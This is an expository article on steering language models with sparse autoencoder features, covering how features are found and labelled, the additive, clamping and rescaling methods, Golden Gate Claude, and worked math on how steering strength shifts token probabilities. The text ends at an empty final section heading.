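# Steering Concept Features in Language Models and Tracing Their Meaning Across Layers

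## What a concept feature is

A concept feature is a direction in a language model's internal state that tends to be active when a concept, such as London, is present. Steering a model means changing that state while the model runs, most often by amplifying a feature. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) reports that steering the small open model Gemma 2 2B very strongly towards a London feature narrowed its output to fashion shows and art exhibitions in the city. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) traces that feature back through the model and finds fashion-related features in earlier layers.

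The London feature may contain fashion, but that claim has no clear meaning until one knows how researchers find a feature and where its name comes from.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25, and its vectors have 2,304 dimensions. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It picks the next token using these scores, appends it to the text and starts again.

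Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. For example, in a sentence that mentions London and later says "the city", attention can copy information about London to the position of "city". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block is a small conventional neural network that works on each position separately.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described both blocks as reading from and writing to one running vector at each position, the residual stream. If $h_{n-1}$ is the residual stream before layer $n$, and $a_n$ and $m_n$ are the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP blocks, then, leaving out some normalisation steps,

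$$h_n = h_{n-1} + a_n + m_n .$$

The residual stream after any layer is the original embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far. What one block adds stays there unless a later block cancels it. Steering adds a vector to the stream, which is the same operation the model's own blocks perform.

Because of this additive structure, the individual coordinates of the residual stream also need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that if the whole space were rotated, and every matrix that touches it were rotated to match, the model would behave exactly as before, so anyone looking for concepts in the residual stream has to look for directions rather than individual coordinates.

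### Why directions, and why so many

Individual neurons are poor units of meaning because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The alternative is the linear representation hypothesis: a model represents a concept as a direction, and the strength of the concept as the distance along it. On this view an internal state is approximately a weighted sum,

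$$h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i ,$$

where each $d_i$ is the direction for one concept and nearly all of the weights $a_i$ are zero at any given moment. Laptev and colleagues distinguish a strong version, on which all representations are linear, from a weak one, on which most are linear and one-dimensional. Steering along a single direction needs only the weak version, and only for the concept in question.

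A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model represents more concepts than that. The proposed explanation, called superposition, is that the model uses directions that are only nearly perpendicular and therefore interfere somewhat with each other. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. In its set-up, which *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) restates, a network compresses a list of feature values $f$ into a vector with fewer dimensions than there are features, $x = Wf$, and is trained to recover the values as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}x + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent, the trained network represents more features than $x$ has dimensions.

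Five features in a plane, for instance, can point to the corners of a regular pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72° apart. *Math for AI safety* (2026) uses this example to quantify the interference. If two neighbours are both present at strength 1, reading off either one gives 1.31 instead of 1, because the cosine of 72° is about 0.31. High-dimensional spaces can hold many more directions with little overlap. For a fixed small overlap $\varepsilon$ between unit vectors, the number that fit into $n$ dimensions grows exponentially with $\varepsilon^2 n$.

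It is less certain how far this describes real language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* called it "very unclear" what to generalise from its tiny networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that "more features than dimensions" is an incomplete claim until someone specifies which features count as recoverable, since directions can overlap so much that no linear readout recovers the features' values accurately.

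### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Suppose the picture is roughly right. Nobody hands the researcher a list of the directions $d_i$, so she has to learn one from examples of the model's internal states. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The language model itself stays frozen throughout. In the notation of Laptev and colleagues, an SAE does two things to a state $h$:

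$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The first half, the encoder, gives $z$, a long list of activations with one number per feature, most of them zero. The decoder then multiplies each activation by that feature's column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and adds the results to give the reconstruction $\hat h$. A feature's column is its decoder vector, which people normally use to steer with the feature.

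Training minimises a sum of two losses. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert ,$$

averaged over many states, with $d_i$ now standing for decoder vector $i$. The first term punishes poor reconstruction. The second punishes activity, so the SAE gets by with few active features, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. (The length of the decoder vector appears in the penalty because the SAE could otherwise cheat, by making the activations tiny and the decoder vectors enormous.)

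A case small enough to check by hand has three features in two dimensions. Call them London, weddings and computer code, and space their decoder vectors 120° apart:

$$d_1=(1,\,0),\quad d_2=(-0.5,\;0.87),\quad d_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

Suppose the encoder uses the same three vectors, with ReLU as the activation function and all biases zero. A state with only London active, at strength 2, is $(2, 0)$. The encoder's raw readings are 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU turns them into 2, 0 and 0. The decoder then returns $(2, 0)$ exactly, even though the three concepts share two dimensions.

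Adding weddings at strength 1 changes the state to $(1.5,\,0.87)$ and the raw readings to 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The code now omits weddings and gives London a strength of 1.5 instead of 2, and the reconstruction has a squared error of 0.75. The code (2, 1, 0) would reconstruct the state exactly, but an encoder made of one matrix multiplication and a ReLU cannot produce the exact code for every pair of features in this arrangement. The scheme depends on features rarely being active together.

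ReLU also fails to remove false readings in some arrangements. In the pentagon, a single feature at strength 1 produces a false reading of 0.31 on each of its two neighbours, and ReLU keeps both. The SAEs behind most of the Gemma results instead use JumpReLU, which sets a threshold for each feature and outputs zero below it. A threshold of 0.5 would remove both false readings and leave the true one unchanged. TopK, another common choice, keeps the $k$ largest readings and discards the rest.

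Real dictionaries are far larger. The London feature comes from an SAE with 16,384 features for the 2,304-dimensional residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. This SAE is part of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. For 82% of the features in their smallest SAE, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so most of these features were not simply copies of individual neurons. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's states, which leaves up to 35% unexplained.

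### Where the labels come from

A trained SAE is a set of numbered directions with no names. To name one, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and ask another language model what they have in common. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) did this for an SAE on the small model SmolLM2. They processed 1.7 million sentences, kept the top 16 contexts for each of 36,864 features, and asked GPT5-mini for a short description beginning "This neuron captures". Some of the labels are specific, such as one for the verb "click" in software instructions. Another covers file extensions, abbreviations like M.V.P., and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal", and seems to list what was in the 16 contexts rather than describe a single concept.

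For Gemma 2 2B, the labels usually come from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) mapped 16,384 labelled Gemma Scope features in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* and found that many concern programming, probably because much of the training data does too. The London feature is labelled "mentions of London and its associated contexts", which is already fairly broad.

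Labels made this way describe a feature's strongest activations. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate roughly a thousand activations for each of four hand-picked features and found that strong activations fitted the label very well and weak ones less well. Their Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, was weakly active for similar bridges and other monuments. They had more trouble measuring whether a feature is active on all the text that its label fits. The labelling procedure also uses only the input text and doesn't test how the feature affects the model's output.

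### Three things that "meaning" can mean

People who talk about the semantic content of a feature may mean any of three things: the texts that activate it, which its label is meant to describe; its effect on what the model writes when someone amplifies it; or its neighbours, the other features whose decoder vectors point in a similar direction. The standard measure of how closely two vectors align is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

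The SAE equations don't guarantee agreement between the texts that activate a feature, the effect of amplifying it, and the similarity of its decoder vector to others. The encoder determines when the feature is active. Amplifying the feature adds its decoder vector, which was trained for reconstruction, and the effect on the text depends on what all the later layers do with that vector. Cosine similarity between decoder vectors does not depend on the activating texts or the later layers.

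The text that activates a feature and the feature's effect on the model's output need not involve the same concept, but sometimes they do. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet are almost all on references to the bridge. When Templeton and colleagues held the feature at ten times its maximum normal activation, the model described itself as the bridge. The feature's nearest neighbours include features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, while those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away.

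A month feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on words like "January", but Chalnev and colleagues found that steering with its decoder vector makes the model write the digits of years. They then saw that the feature is active only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year would naturally come next. The effect therefore makes sense, but one could not have predicted it from the label "months". They call the example cherry-picked, and it doesn't show how common such features are. They also report another feature of the same type, which is active on the word "say", and amplifying it raises the activation of a feature for "hello".

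Features with similar decoder vectors can also differ in their effects on the output. In an early experiment on the first-generation Gemma 2B model, Chalnev and colleagues searched for features related to a wedding feature, first by similar decoder vectors and then by similar effects. Marriage, husband and wife appeared in both sets of results. Venues, photography, ceremonies and in-laws appeared only when they compared effects, and parents and siblings only when they compared decoder vectors. This is weak evidence, because it is one example and the researchers judged by eye which features belonged in the group. It is still a reason for care with the fashion features in the layers before the London feature, since Laptev and colleagues found those by comparing decoder vectors.

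### A dictionary is not the list of concepts

The features an SAE finds depend heavily on the SAE, so it is hard to treat them as the model's own inventory of concepts, with one feature for each. In the work of Templeton and colleagues, the SAE with about a million features had one feature for San Francisco, the one with four million had two, and the one with 34 million had eleven, each more specific than the original. This is called feature splitting, and it leaves no obvious answer to which of the three SAEs has the real San Francisco feature.

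A subtler problem is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's role. Suppose every mention of Big Ben adds two perpendicular directions of length 1 to the residual stream, one for London and one for the clock tower. Two separate features, each active at strength 1, would incur a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. A single Big Ben feature pointing halfway between the two directions, active at strength 1.41, gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. The penalty therefore favors including the London direction in the Big Ben feature's decoder vector and leaving the London feature inactive on those texts. The London feature's label wouldn't indicate this gap, and the Big Ben feature would contain a London component that its label might omit.

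Some concepts may not be single directions. The days of the week, for example, form a cycle, which takes at least two dimensions to represent. An SAE would have to split such a concept across several features.

Some concepts have no feature of their own. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. They note that a missing feature does not imply missing information, since several broader features can together identify one place. Chalnev and colleagues had to combine features in this way when they repeated their steering experiments on Gemma 2 9B, a larger model of the same family. The SAE they used had no feature that was active only on London, so they steered with a mixture of three features for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom.

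## How a feature is steered and what the coefficient measures

Researchers steer with a feature by adding its decoder vector to the residual stream, holding its activation at a chosen value, or multiplying its existing activation. All three methods move the state along the feature's decoder vector, but how far they move it at a given token can differ a lot.

### Adding, clamping and rescaling

Let $h$ be the residual stream at one token position, $z_i$ the activation of feature $i$ there, and $d_i$ the feature's decoder vector. Adding is the simplest method:

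$$h' = h + c\,d_i ,$$

where $c$ is the coefficient. The same vector goes in whatever the text is about. This method needs only one column of the decoder, so nobody has to run the SAE while the model writes, and no reconstruction error arises. Chalnev and colleagues add their vectors after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at every token position.

Clamping sets the feature's activation to a fixed value $\alpha$, whatever it was before. Templeton and colleagues run the SAE on $h$ to get the activations $z$ and the reconstruction $\hat h$, and keep the reconstruction error $e = h - \hat h$. They then replace $z_i$ with $\alpha$, decode again and put the error back:

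$$h' = \hat h(z \text{ with } z_i=\alpha) + e .$$

Only one term in the decoder's sum has changed, by $(\alpha - z_i)\,d_i$, so the whole procedure reduces to

$$h' = h + (\alpha - z_i)\,d_i .$$

Clamping is equivalent to additive steering with a coefficient that changes at each token. The error $e$ cancels out of the final formula only because the researchers add it back. If they left it out, the steered state would lose everything the SAE fails to reconstruct, even when $\alpha$ equals the feature's current activation.

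Rescaling multiplies the present activation by a factor $s$. With the error put back in the same way,

$$h' = h + (s-1)\,z_i\,d_i .$$

Multiplying a feature's activation $z_i$ by 2 doubles the feature's contribution, and multiplying by 0 removes the contribution. Where the feature is inactive, $z_i$ is zero, so rescaling has no effect. Rescaling can therefore strengthen a London feature in a text that already mentions London, but it can't introduce the feature into an unrelated text such as a soup recipe.

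The small example with three features in two dimensions shows what the error term does. A state with London at strength 2 and weddings at strength 1 was $(1.5,\,0.87)$, which the SAE encoded as London at 1.5 only. The reconstruction is then $(1.5,\,0)$ and the error is $(0,\,0.87)$. Clamping London to 5 gives $(5,\,0)$ plus the error, or $(5,\,0.87)$, which is the state with London at strength 5.5 and weddings still at 1. The error term preserved weddings even though the SAE had missed it. London ends up at 5.5 because clamping sets the SAE's activation for London, not the concept's true strength in the state. Multiplying the weddings activation by any factor would change nothing, because the SAE gives that feature an activation of zero even though the concept is present.

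These edits are normally applied at the layer on which the SAE was trained, since a decoder vector is a direction in that layer's states. Templeton and colleagues clamped features at every token position in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) also clamped at every position, including the beginning-of-sequence token, at layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B. The intervention therefore applies to both the prompt and each token the model generates.

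The methods also differ in how much computation they require. Clamping and rescaling require the feature's current activation at every token. With a JumpReLU SAE, computing it takes only that feature's encoder weights, bias and threshold. A TopK SAE requires the whole encoder, because a feature is active only if its pre-activation is among the k largest.

### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known case of feature steering is Golden Gate Claude, a steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic opened to the public for 24 hours in May 2024. Templeton and colleagues published their work on the Golden Gate Bridge feature that same week. According to the announcement, the model would tell a user who asked how to spend $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. Asked for a love story, it would write about a car that can't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day, and asked what it imagined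 it looked like, it would probably say that it looked like the bridge. The announcement doesn't give the clamping value of the public version. In their paper, Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature to ten times the highest activation observed on the SAE's training data.

Anthropic called the method a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, which is a fair description of the choice of direction. However, setting a feature to ten times its maximum at every token puts it far outside its range in ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times the maximum, and they typically had to leave the observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because a concept normally activates several related features together, whereas steering changes only one of them.

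The required strength varied from feature to feature. A feature for transit infrastructure needed only five times its maximum to make the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not. Negative values also work, even though the encoder never produces them, because the model just receives a negative multiple of the decoder vector. When the researchers clamped a feature for code errors to a large negative value on a prompt containing a bug, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. At around 100 times the maximum in either direction, the output typically broke down, for example into one token repeated indefinitely.

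### Why a bare coefficient means nothing across models

Readers can at least compare "ten times the maximum" with the feature's normal behaviour, but they can't judge a bare coefficient such as $c = 400$ without knowing the length of the vector $h$ before steering. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured this length, the norm $\lVert h\rVert$, at the steered layers of three small instruction-tuned models. The mean was about 1577 at layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B, 772 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and 35 at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B.

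A coefficient of 400 is a quarter of the mean norm in Qwen, about half of it in Gemma and more than eleven times the mean norm in Llama. A coefficient of 10 is 29% of the norm in Llama but less than 1% in Qwen. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore swept a different range in each model, up to ±1000 in Qwen, ±400 in Gemma and ±10 in Llama.

Even within one model, coefficients can't always be compared directly, because norms change from layer to layer. Chalnev and colleagues saw the London output turn to fashion at coefficients above 160, but they steered layer 12 of the base version of Gemma 2 2B. The norm of 772 comes from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned version on chat prompts, so 160 can't be divided by it. The length of the steering vector also matters. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen summed three unit decoder vectors in Qwen, the sum had length 1.91, so a coefficient of 500 moved the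 state by about 955.

### The geometry of a steered state

A better measure is the relative strength $r = c/\lVert h\rVert$, and some school geometry then tells us how far steering changes the state. Take a steering vector $u$ of length 1 that is perpendicular to $h$, and let $h' = h + cu$. By Pythagoras,

$$\lVert h'\rVert = \sqrt{\lVert h\rVert^2 + c^2} = \lVert h\rVert\sqrt{1+r^2} .$$

Because $h\cdot u = 0$, the dot product $h'\cdot h$ is still $\lVert h\rVert^2$, and $h'\cdot u$ is $c$. Dividing by the lengths gives the two cosines:

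$$\cos(h',h)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}, \qquad \cos(h',u)=\frac{r}{\sqrt{1+r^2}} .$$

| Relative strength $r$ | New norm ÷ old norm | Cosine with old state | Cosine with feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 4.12 | 0.24 | 0.97 |

It is reasonable to start by assuming that $h$ and $u$ are perpendicular, since the cosine between two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically has a magnitude of only about 0.02. The assumption is less accurate where the feature is already strongly active. If the angle between $h$ and $u$ is $\theta$, the norm grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+2r\cos\theta+r^2}$.

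The cosines probably matter more than the growth in norm. The later blocks of these models rescale their input to a standard length before using it, which removes most of the growth but doesn't change the mixture of directions. The input to the next block is an equal mixture of the old state and the feature at $r = 1$, and almost entirely the feature at $r = 4$.

Strong steering also makes the states at different token positions more similar. If two positions start with perpendicular states of equal norm, the cosine between them after steering is $r^2/(1+r^2)$, which is 0.8 at $r=2$ and 0.94 at $r=4$. Later layers then have much less information to distinguish one word from another, which may be partly why very strong steering ends in repetition.

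Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen checked the geometry by steering one Qwen feature at a coefficient of −1000. The norm grew by a factor of 1.57, and the cosine with the old state was 0.64. These values are slightly puzzling. With the reported mean norm of 1577, $r$ would be 0.63, and the formulas, which don't depend on the coefficient's sign, would give 1.18 and 0.84. The measured values instead fit $r \approx 1.2$, which implies a norm of about 830.

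The geometry seems fine, but the figure of 1577 doesn't fit. With a norm of 830, the formulas give 1.17 and 0.86 at a coefficient of −500, against measured values of 1.17 and 0.85. At −1500 they give 2.07 and 0.48, against measured values of 2.07 and 0.49.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen attribute the gap to the positions in the generated text, which have a mean norm of about 840. But they also state that these measurements average over the prompt positions, as does the mean of 1577. A few prompt positions with very large norms would reconcile the numbers. For example, if nineteen positions have a norm of 800 and one has a norm of 16,300, the mean norm is 1575. Yet at a coefficient of 1000, the average growth in norm is 1.57 and the average cosine is 0.64, because steering barely changes the one large vector but changes the other nineteen a lot. This is only a guess about Qwen, although the first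 position in a sequence often has an unusually large norm in transformers. If it is right, the median norm would be a safer reference than the mean.

### Three ways to set the strength

Steering strength can be measured in multiples of the feature's maximum activation, as Templeton and colleagues did. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) did the same in *AxBench*, a benchmark that compares steering methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took each SAE feature's maximum from Neuronpedia, multiplied it by 14 factors, and generated answers to ten instructions at each factor. They used half of the instructions to choose the best factor and the other half to score it.

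Setting the coefficient as a multiple of the feature's maximum activation ties it to the feature's natural range, but gives little indication of how large the change is relative to the rest of the state. An attempt to repeat the Golden Gate demonstration in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using an Eiffel Tower feature at layer 15, ran into this problem. The feature's maximum activation was 4.77 and states at that layer had a norm of roughly 15, so ten times the maximum would have been about three times the norm. Coefficients above 20 already produced gibberish almost every time. The best results came at about half the norm, or roughly twice the maximum. It is unclear whether Claude 3 Sonnet tolerated ten times the maximum because its feature was small relative to the state or because the model was more robust.

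The alternative is to set $c$ as a fraction of the residual norm, which makes the size of the push comparable across models and layers. Pushes of the same relative size can still have different effects. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that steering along features damaged the text differently from steering along random directions, even when the norm ratio and the cosine with the original state were nearly identical.

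To account for this sensitivity to direction, Chalnev and colleagues chose each vector's coefficient so that steering raised the cross-entropy loss by 0.5 above that of the unsteered model. Cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a rise of 0.5 means that the geometric mean of this probability falls to about 61% of its former value. Vectors to which the model is more sensitive therefore get smaller coefficients.

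The loss rule suited Chalnev and colleagues' aim of measuring the effects of some 50,000 vectors without leaving some too weak to matter and others so strong that they broke the model. But it equalises disruption rather than steering success, because a vector can raise the loss by 0.5 without bringing in the intended concept at all. When they compared steering methods on tasks such as London and weddings, they tried a range of coefficients for each method.

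Jørgensen and Hansen also tried a range of clamping values, from 100 to 575 in steps of 25, and chose the best for each feature-label pair. They used separate instructions to choose the value and to score it. They present this as a departure from AxBench, which they say applied one value to all features, but Wu and colleagues write in the AxBench paper that they chose the factor independently for every concept.

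### Whether clamping beats adding

The evidence conflicts on whether adding or clamping works better. Wu and colleagues used adding for their main SAE results, tested clamping separately, and found it less effective on the Gemma models. In the experiment with the Eiffel Tower feature on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, however, clamping led to more references to the tower than adding did, both by the count of the word "Eiffel" and in the ratings of a language model that judged the answers. Clamping did not lower the ratings for fluency or for following the instruction.

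Clamping a feature to $\alpha$ and adding $\alpha$ times its decoder vector are identical on tokens where the feature is inactive. Where the feature is active, clamping adds less of the vector, because SAE activations are never negative. If clamping works better, it should be because it avoids steering too strongly on tokens where the feature is already active, which will include many tokens of an answer that has begun to discuss the Eiffel Tower.

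This fits one explanation offered for the Llama result, that clamping prevents extreme activations. It fits less well with another, that clamping overcomes other features that suppress the Eiffel Tower. Suppression in earlier layers can at most bring the feature's activation down to zero, where the two methods coincide, and neither method does anything further about suppression in later layers. (This assumes clamping through the SAE's encoder, as in the formula above. A version that fixed the state's component along the decoder vector could also correct for a negative component.)

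Adding and clamping can differ proportionally more at lower strengths. If the feature's activation stays within its usual maximum $m$, adding $10m$ leaves it between $10m$ and $11m$, while clamping holds it at $10m$. The choice between the two methods would therefore hardly have mattered in the Golden Gate example, which used that strength. At twice the maximum, which is about where the Llama experiment ended up, adding can produce an activation up to 50% higher than clamping.

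Neither result is conclusive. The Llama experiment tested one feature in one model, and its scores varied widely from prompt to prompt. The experimenter also tuned the coefficient for adding and used it for clamping without retuning. The Gemma comparison covered different concepts and used SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B to steer the instruction-tuned version. That mismatch might hurt clamping more than adding, because only clamping depends on the encoder's output at every token.

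Jørgensen and Hansen clamped features in Gemma 2 9B and came close to the AxBench score of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method. In the original benchmark, SAE steering had averaged 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 2, against 0.615 for LoRA. But Jørgensen and Hansen also selected and labelled their features by a different procedure, using tagged posts from Stack Exchange, so we can't tell whether clamping caused the improvement.

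## What happens to the text as the coefficient grows

As the coefficient grows, steered text usually goes through the same stages. Very weak steering has little visible effect. With stronger steering, the model includes the concept in an otherwise sensible answer, then writes about almost nothing else, and finally repeats itself or produces nonsense.

The Eiffel Tower experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct covered this whole range with 50 prompts. The model began to mention the tower when the coefficient approached half the norm of the residual stream, and the ratings for fluency and following the instruction dropped abruptly at about the same point. At still higher coefficients, the answers no longer mentioned the tower because the model was writing strings such as "E E E E E".

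Different prompts reach these stages at different coefficients. At a coefficient of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" as if it were a large metal structure, but a request for business ideas got an ordinary answer with at most a hint of French food and culture. At 11, the business ideas clearly featured the Eiffel Tower, while "Who are you?" produced repetitive gibberish. A curve averaged over many prompts is therefore smoother than the curve for any single prompt.

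### How one word overtakes another

The score $\ell_t$ that the model gives to a possible next token $t$ is called the token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_s e^{\ell_s}} .$$

Suppose steering shifts the logits linearly, so that a coefficient $c$ adds $c\,g_t$ to the logit of token $t$. The number $g_t$ is the token's gain. This would be exactly true if someone added the steering vector just before a purely linear readout, and the gain would then be the dot product of the steering vector with the token's output vector. Since $e^{\ell_t + c g_t} = e^{\ell_t}e^{c g_t}$, the steered probability is

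$$p_c(t) \propto p_0(t)\,e^{c\,g_t} ,$$

where $p_0(t)$ is the probability without steering. Each token's original probability gets multiplied by a factor that is exponential in the coefficient, and the results are then rescaled to sum to 1.

In an invented example, the starting probabilities for the next word are 0.09 for "London", 0.01 for "fashion" and 0.90 for all other words combined. The gains are 1 for "London", 1.5 for "fashion" and 0 for the rest.

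| Coefficient $c$ | Other | London | Fashion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 8 | <0.01 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

At $c = 4$ the steering seems to match the feature's label, since "London" is the most likely token. By $c = 8$ the most likely token is "fashion". Steering multiplies the odds between any two tokens by $e^{c(g_a-g_b)}$. "Fashion" starts out nine times less likely than "London", but its gain is 0.5 higher, so the two become equally likely at $c = \ln 9/0.5 \approx 4.4$. Under this formula, the token with the highest gain eventually becomes the most likely, however unlikely it was at the start.

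"London" loses ground even though steering keeps raising its logit. The reason is in the derivative

$$\frac{d}{dc}\ln p_c(t) = g_t - \bar g_c ,$$

where $\bar g_c$ is the average gain over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token becomes more likely only while its gain is above this average. As probability moves towards high-gain tokens the average rises, and it passes the gain of "London" at about $c = 3.5$, where "London" peaks at 0.52.

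These numbers are made up and are not the gains of the real London feature. In a real model, the gains vary with the coefficient and the position because the layers after the steered one are not linear. The unsteered probabilities also change with every token the model writes. Once a text has mentioned a fashion show, for example, more fashion words are likely with or without steering. But the example shows that increasing the coefficient on a fixed steering vector can be enough for a secondary association to overtake the main one.

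### What normalisation changes

According to the linear formula, the highest-gain token approaches a probability of 1. Real models rescale the final state to a standard length before they compute the logits, so the logits can't keep growing. If the steering vector is perpendicular to the state and nothing but this rescaling comes after it, the geometry of the steered state gives

$$\ell_t(r) = \frac{\ell_t(0) + r\,G_t}{\sqrt{1+r^2}} ,$$

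where $r = c/\lVert h\rVert$ is the relative strength and $G_t = \lVert h\rVert\,g_t$. For small $r$ this is nearly the linear shift from before. As $r$ grows, the term $\ell_t(0)$, which is the only one that depends on the prompt, shrinks towards zero, and the logits approach $G_t$.

If the state in the invented example has a norm of 4, then at $c = 8$ "fashion" has a probability of 0.68 and "London" 0.30, instead of 0.86 and 0.14. No matter how large the coefficient gets, "fashion" never goes above 0.88 and "London" never falls below 0.12. A soup recipe in which "London" started at one in a million would end up with the same probabilities.

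Strong steering also makes the states at different positions more alike, so the model draws each new token from nearly the same distribution, regardless of what the user asked or what it has just written. If the model always picked the most likely token, it would repeat the same token indefinitely.

### A theory of steering strength and its tests

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove a version of this argument in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. They steer with a difference of means rather than an SAE feature. This vector is the average state over texts that express a concept minus the average over texts that don't.

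The theorems need strong assumptions. They assume that a concept is a set of tokens and that no token belongs to two concepts. Each context contains tokens from only one concept, and a token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after a context of another. The model has one freely chosen vector for each context and a linear readout, and it has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to neat sets of tokens.

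With these assumptions, the gain of a token $z$ is its log-odds

$$M(z) = \frac1q\sum_{i\in P}\ln p(z\mid c_i) - \frac1q\sum_{i\in N}\ln p(z\mid c_i) ,$$

where $P$ and $N$ are the $q$ contexts with the concept and the $q$ contexts without it that went into the steering vector. Most tokens then behave like "London" in the example: their probability rises to a single peak and falls afterwards. Target-concept tokens with the highest log-odds keep rising, and off-target tokens with the lowest keep falling. The total probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve.

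In this theory, words from another concept can't overtake words from the target concept as the coefficient grows. Tokens of the target concept all have positive log-odds, and all other tokens have log-odds of zero or less, so words outside the concept peak earlier than words inside it. "Fashion" could overtake "London" only if both belonged to the same concept or if the model violated the assumption that concepts are cleanly separated. The theory therefore explains how one word replaces another as the coefficient grows, but not why a word from an apparently different subject has such a high gain.

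The theory also covers the damage to the model as a whole. Near zero, the cross-entropy loss rises with the square of the coefficient:

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE} \approx \tfrac12\,\alpha^2\sum_j \pi_j \,\mathrm{Var}_j\big(M(Z)\big) ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the coefficient, $\pi_j$ is the frequency of context $j$, and the variance is over the tokens that can follow it. Doubling a small coefficient quadruples the damage. There is no linear term because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of the loss, so any push in either direction makes it worse.

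Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved, without using the assumptions about concepts, that in a transformer with the usual normalisation, the logits approach a limit as the coefficient grows. This limit depends only on the steering vector and not on the prompt, so the loss should level off at very high strengths.

The researchers tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, and on twelve concepts such as joy, evil and medicine. The loss, measured on a million tokens of web text, had the predicted U shape around a steering strength of zero and levelled off at both ends. As the strength grew, the probabilities of most tokens they tracked rose to a peak and then fell, while a few tokens came to dominate. At a strength of 200, the likeliest words for joy included "happiness" and "laughter". For some concepts, the likeliest words included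 looser associations, such as "religious" for optimism and "robot" for coding.

The match is weaker for the S-shaped curve. They sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and had another model, Gemma 3 12B, mark whether the concept was present. They describe the prediction as "more often true than false". Hard concepts such as lying gave messier curves than easy ones such as joy, and sometimes punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and displaced the concept. The tokens with the most extreme log-odds dominated when they steered the final layer, but generally not when they steered middle layers. This is roughly what we would expect if the linear formula holds near the output and the blocks between the middle layers and the output change the gains.

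### Where the sweet spot lies

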